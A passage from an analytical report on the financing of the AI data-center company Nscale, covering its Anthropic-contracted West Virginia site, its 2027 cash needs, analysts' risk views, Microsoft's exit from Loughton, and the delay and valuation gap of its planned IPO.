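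A lower interest rate would help only a little. At 7%, the yearly payment on a $21 billion loan would fall by about $0.3 billion, raising the cash available for each dollar due from $1.19 to $1.27. Repaying part of the loan after the contract ends would help more. If Nscale could defer $5 billion this way, the yearly payment would fall to $4.0 billion even at 9%. This is reasonable because the building and power plant should last much longer than the chips, but the lenders would then depend on Anthropic renewing or someone else renting the site.

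The owners would also need the site to earn money after Anthropic's contract ended. With a $21 billion loan at 9%, they would receive about $5.4 billion over six years on a $9 billion investment, so they would profit only if the site earned them more than $3.6 billion after the contract. This estimate is sensitive to running costs, which may be lower in West Virginia because the site makes its own electricity from cheap gas. If 85% of revenue were left after running costs, the owners would get back $9.8 billion during the contract, which is still a low return for a risky project.

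Nscale could raise the equity by selling its own shares. At the March valuation, selling $9 billion of new shares would give the buyers 38% of the company. It could instead sell part of the West Virginia project to an outside investor. That would avoid diluting its shareholders but give the investor some of the project's profit. Nscale has shared ownership of sites before, including in a joint venture with Aker in Norway.

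### The loan and the contract depend on each other

Because Anthropic can leave if the financing does not come, neither it nor the lenders will want to commit first. Project developers often solve this by having everyone sign at about the same time, with each agreement taking effect only when the others do. The equity must also be in place, since lenders usually want the owners to spend their own money first or at least alongside the loan.

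Nscale will probably find it hardest to borrow the money it needs first. The chips for the Anthropic building would cost about $16 billion at the price in the planning documents, which leaves roughly $14 billion for the building, the power plant and everything else. Nscale can order many of the chips later and borrow against them block by block. But it has to pay for much of the building and power plant before it has any working chips to offer as security, when the risk of delay is greatest. If the equity is $9 billion, it would cover about two-thirds of the $14 billion, and lenders would have to take some construction risk.

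Nvidia's credit backing could also break the circle. A large prepayment from Anthropic would work more directly, because Nscale could spend it on construction. But Anthropic has heavy spending commitments of its own and would probably want protection in case Nscale never finished the site. Nscale could also use the convertible notes to keep building while it negotiated, though $3.36 billion would last only about two months at the average rate of spending above.

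An IPO would provide some of the equity. In August Nscale was reportedly seeking to raise about $3 billion from it, a third of the $9 billion in the middle row of the table. According to 东方财富网, people familiar with the plans said a listing would also give Nscale access to more kinds of debt. Moving the IPO into 2027 therefore delays that access as well as the share sale.

### Does Nscale have enough cash for 2027?

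Nscale first said that its existing resources would last at least 12 months. In an amended filing in November, it said it would need additional financing in 2027: "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth."

Nscale probably now expects to spend faster, or to receive money later, than it did in September. The two statements could both be true, since twelve months from the September filing would end in September 2027 and Nscale might run short only in the last quarter of that year, but a company has little reason to withdraw a reassuring statement that still holds. The change came two days after the Telegraph reported that Nscale might delay the IPO, as Dobler noted in *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026).

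The statement doesn't mean that Nscale is about to fail, because a company that builds data centers spends most of its money on growth and can save a lot by ordering fewer chips or postponing a site. But many of Nscale's sites are already under contract. Postponing them would save cash in 2027 but risk missing the deadlines on which its largest contracts depend.

Josh Payne, the chief executive, reportedly believes Nscale could stay private. That is possible in principle, since Nscale has raised all its money so far without a listing. But staying private would not reduce the $30 billion, and private investors would have to provide several times as much equity as they did in the last two rounds. Some may also be less patient than before, because holders of the convertible notes bought them expecting an IPO.

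Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete, people familiar with the matter said. This saves far less money than the sites require. For example, putting off 500 hires for a year, at $300,000 each, would save $150 million, or 0.5% of the $30 billion. The slowdown could also prove expensive if it left Nscale short of the engineers and construction managers needed to finish the sites on time.

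## How did investors and analysts judge the risk?

The amount of equity Nscale could raise from an IPO depended on how investors valued its contracts. By early December 2026, some investors had suggested valuing the company at $16 billion to $19 billion, while its managers had hoped for more than $30 billion. Microsoft's departure from Loughton probably explains only a small part of this gap, because critics had pointed to the unbuilt data centers well before Microsoft left, and shares in similar companies also fell that autumn.

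Most published opinions on Nscale came from journalists or unnamed investors. The two main exceptions are Violeta Todorova, an analyst, and Gaute Eie, a Norwegian fund manager. Nscale has no listed shares for brokers to cover, and analysts at the banks handling an IPO normally publish nothing about the company until after it lists.

### Doubts before Microsoft left

The first doubts appeared in August, when Nscale was showing investors about $51 billion of contracts. Dina stressed that most of this revenue was still to come. Data Centre Review mentioned Loughton's grid delay in its report on the IPO plan and said that "not every project can be accelerated with financing alone".

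*Nscale IPO* (Todorova, 2026), published on August 31, gave the most detailed assessment of the risk by a named analyst. Todorova noted that a British grid connection can take seven to thirteen years in some areas, and that construction at Loughton had not begun when a Guardian journalist visited in March. She acknowledged that other developers face the same delays, but advised investors to compare Nscale's announcements with what was happening on site.

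She warned that "contracted demand is not necessarily guaranteed demand", citing OpenAI, which had paused its British project with Nscale. The pause is good evidence that an announced project can stop, but weaker evidence about take-or-pay contracts, because OpenAI may never have signed one for the site. She also worried that chips could lose value faster than lenders assumed, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could build enough of their own capacity to need less of Nscale's.

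Todorova thought even the March valuation of $14.6 billion left little room for major mistakes. It was 29 to 37 times Nscale's annual revenue, which she estimated at $400 million to $500 million at the time. She was still using the $51 billion contract total, but the $103.4 billion total would not have resolved her objections, since most of the increase came from Anthropic's unbuilt data center.

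Todorova is a contractor for Leverage Shares, which sells funds that multiply a share's daily gains and losses. Such a firm benefits when traders are interested in a new listing, whether the price rises or falls, so it has no obvious reason to talk Nscale down. She also gave the case for buying, which is that demand for AI computing might grow so quickly that even the largest cloud companies would need capacity from Nscale.

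In early September The Energy Mag noted the execution risk at Monarch, where some of the contracted revenue depended on facilities and equipment still in development. Later that month EconoTimes reported that Nscale, in its prospectus, had described long construction times and access to large amounts of power as limits on the whole industry. This was partly a sales argument, because a company that already controls power is more valuable when power is scarce.

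Headlines soon referred to a "$35 billion IPO", using the valuation of the whole company rather than the sum Nscale hoped to raise. The Week reported that FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' finance blog, thought the valuation looked "heroic" and described it as a bet that investors would stay enthusiastic about computing infrastructure. The Week also found it remarkable that Payne, the chief executive of such a young company, had received £17.2 million in 2025. That was more than half of Nscale's revenue for the year.

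On September 29, The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* directly linked the company's valuation to construction. It noted Nscale's rapid growth and large backlog, but called the company a "puny, relatively new entrant". On October 15, Bloomberg published a feature on how construction delays were complicating the listing.

Before Microsoft left Loughton, investors could already see that Nscale depended on unfinished sites. The prospectus had shown how little of the contract total was for capacity already in service, and the grid delay at Loughton had been public since July. Investors learned from Microsoft's exit that a large customer would leave a very late site instead of waiting for it. Until then, they could have hoped that customers short of computing power would accept long delays.

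### What the supporters' money says

Nscale's supporters had mostly shown their confidence by investing. Nscale listed the trading firms and hedge funds Citadel, Jane Street and Point72 among the backers of its March round. Dell, Lenovo, Nokia and Nvidia also took part, but they sell data-center equipment and could gain from Nscale's growth even if its shares did badly. 8090 Industries had a separate interest because it was a founder of the company that sold Monarch to Nscale.

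The financial firms' investments are better evidence of confidence in Nscale itself, but they came four months before the grid delay at Loughton became public.

Third Point had more information when it led the $3.36 billion sale of convertible notes in late September, because the prospectus for Nscale's New York listing was out by then. The notes' sliding discount to the IPO price would give their holders some protection if Nscale listed at a lower price than it hoped. Buying the notes therefore suggests that Third Point expected Nscale to list or repay its debt, but it is weak evidence that the fund thought the company was worth $35 billion.

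### How people reacted to Microsoft's exit

When news of Microsoft's exit broke on October 18, Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, called it a "massive setback" for Nscale's planned IPO and described the Loughton deal as critical. This was the journalist's own judgment, and it seems too strong if it refers to Nscale's finances, since Loughton was a small part of the company's planned capacity. Wheatley also wrote that Nscale's other Microsoft projects were still believed to be on track, and Nscale said the grid problem did not affect them.

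Nscale had no share price, but one of its largest backers, the Norwegian group Aker, trades in Oslo. Osgjerd and Strøm (2026), in *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*, reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that Aker's shares fell after the power problems and Microsoft's withdrawal. The fall is only a rough measure of what investors thought of Nscale, because Aker owns other large businesses and AI shares were falling elsewhere too.

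Eie, the investment director of Eika Kapitalforvaltning, told NRK that the situation closely resembled the bursting of the dot-com bubble in 2000. He said investors feared the start of a domino effect, and he was unsure how fast AI would develop and how many people would use it. A working grid connection at Loughton would not have resolved these concerns. As a fund manager, Eie has an interest in how shares perform, but he was not selling Nscale shares.

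Other investors in the same NRK article were positive and thought data centers could become an important Norwegian industry if the projects started operating quickly. Nscale told NRK that its Glomfjord site was four months behind schedule, compared with the six months Bloomberg had reported, and a 200-room floating hotel had arrived to house the workers.

### From "on schedule" to 2027

In August, reports put the IPO as early as September. US rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the formal presentations to investors. Nscale published its prospectus on September 18, so it could not have listed before October. On October 18, Dina still expected the IPO as soon as that month.

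Ten days later, the press reported on a memo in which Payne told staff that the listing was on schedule and that Nscale was aiming for a $30 billion valuation. Payne had good reason to reassure employees, but the memo still makes it less likely that Microsoft's exit alone had caused Nscale to abandon its timetable. The target was 14% below the $35 billion in the headlines, though Nscale may never have formally adopted the higher figure.

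On November 5, news broke that Microsoft had declined to expand in Texas. *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) linked this directly to the listing. The headline of 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单，AI数据中心建设与算力需求面临重新定价* (2026) suggested more broadly that investors might reprice data-center construction and demand for computing.

The situation in Texas, like the dependence on unbuilt sites, already existed when Nscale filed in September. But investors who had counted on the expansion had to lower their growth estimates after the news, and some may have wondered what else they did not know.

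On November 10 the Telegraph reported that executives were considering delaying the listing until 2027. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). By December 3, according to 东方财富网, people familiar with the plans were describing a listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change.

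Accounting rules may be one reason for the March timing. From mid-February, a company like Nscale normally has to include audited 2026 accounts in its IPO prospectus, and the audit takes time. The delay would also let Nscale show investors a full year's results and perhaps more data centers in service, which could ease some of their doubts.

### The valuation gap

The same December report gave the investors' range of $16 billion to $19 billion, which the table compares with earlier valuations. For March, the table uses the $38.0 billion of contracts Nscale had at the end of 2025. For the others, it uses the $103.4 billion in the prospectus.

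| Valuation | Whose number | Value per dollar of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $14.6 billion | investors in the March 2026 round | 38 cents |
| $35 billion | press reports in September 2026 | 34 cents |
| $30 billion | Payne's target in October 2026 | 29 cents |
| $16–19 billion | investors, date unknown | 15–18 cents |

Nscale's contract total had nearly tripled since the end of 2025. A $35 billion valuation would have reflected most of that growth, but the investors' range reflected very little of it. That caution is reasonable for contracts that need tens of billions of dollars of construction before they earn anything, especially when so much of the total depends on one unbuilt site.

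The investors' range of $16 billion to $19 billion was 10% to 30% above the March valuation, but earlier shareholders might not have gained that much. If the range included the $4.2 billion of shares that noteholders would receive at a 20% discount, the rest of the company would be worth $11.8 billion to $14.8 billion, and the March investors would roughly break even at best.

Nobody has reported when the investors gave their range. US rules let a company sound out large investors before it sets a price, and Nscale was already showing them figures in August, so the range could date from before or after October 18. Investors could have known about the grid delay in either case, but they may not have known that Microsoft had left. Nscale had not yet offered shares at any price, so the range was not a formal bid.

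### Did Loughton delay the IPO?

东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributed Nscale's IPO delay to both wavering confidence in AI infrastructure and obstacles at the company's sites in Britain and Norway. The order of events suggests that the wider market mattered more than the site problems.

Investors were wary of neoclouds in general, many of which were borrowing heavily to build. Dina noted that CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in the week before the Telegraph's report, their worst week since November 2025. By then the Australian company Firmus had also abandoned its IPO after failing to attract enough support. Microsoft's exit cannot have caused CoreWeave's fall unless the news had leaked, and even then Loughton would have been too small to explain much of it.

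The pressure continued after Payne's memo. CoreWeave and Nebius shares sold off heavily in November and were still far below their earlier highs in early December, 东方财富网 reported. Investors often value a new company by comparing it with similar publicly traded ones, so these falls would have lowered what they were willing to pay for Nscale even if all its sites had been on time. Another worry arose in early November, when Texas's governor-elect pledged to halt data-center approvals until lawmakers had addressed residents' interests, according to EconoTimes.

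Loughton probably had little direct effect on the valuation. Even if the contract total included the site, Loughton probably accounted for no more than about 5% of it. Cutting the $30 billion target valuation by 5% would remove $1.5 billion, but the investors' range was $11 billion to $14 billion below the target.

The indirect effect could have been larger. When a customer leaves one late site, it can lead investors, especially nervous ones, to expect less revenue from the other sites. Suppose investors thought Nscale would be worth $35 billion if it delivered its sites and $5 billion if it failed. An offer of $17.5 billion, the middle of their range of offers, would imply a 42% chance of delivery. If falling valuations of similar companies had cut both values by a quarter, the same offer would imply a 61% chance.

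The low range may reflect serious doubts that Nscale would finish its data centers, or moderate doubts at a time when every neocloud was worth less, so we can't infer from it how likely investors thought Nscale was to finish. Microsoft's departure from Loughton probably added to those doubts, but Nscale would have struggled to list at $30 billion that autumn even if Microsoft had stayed.
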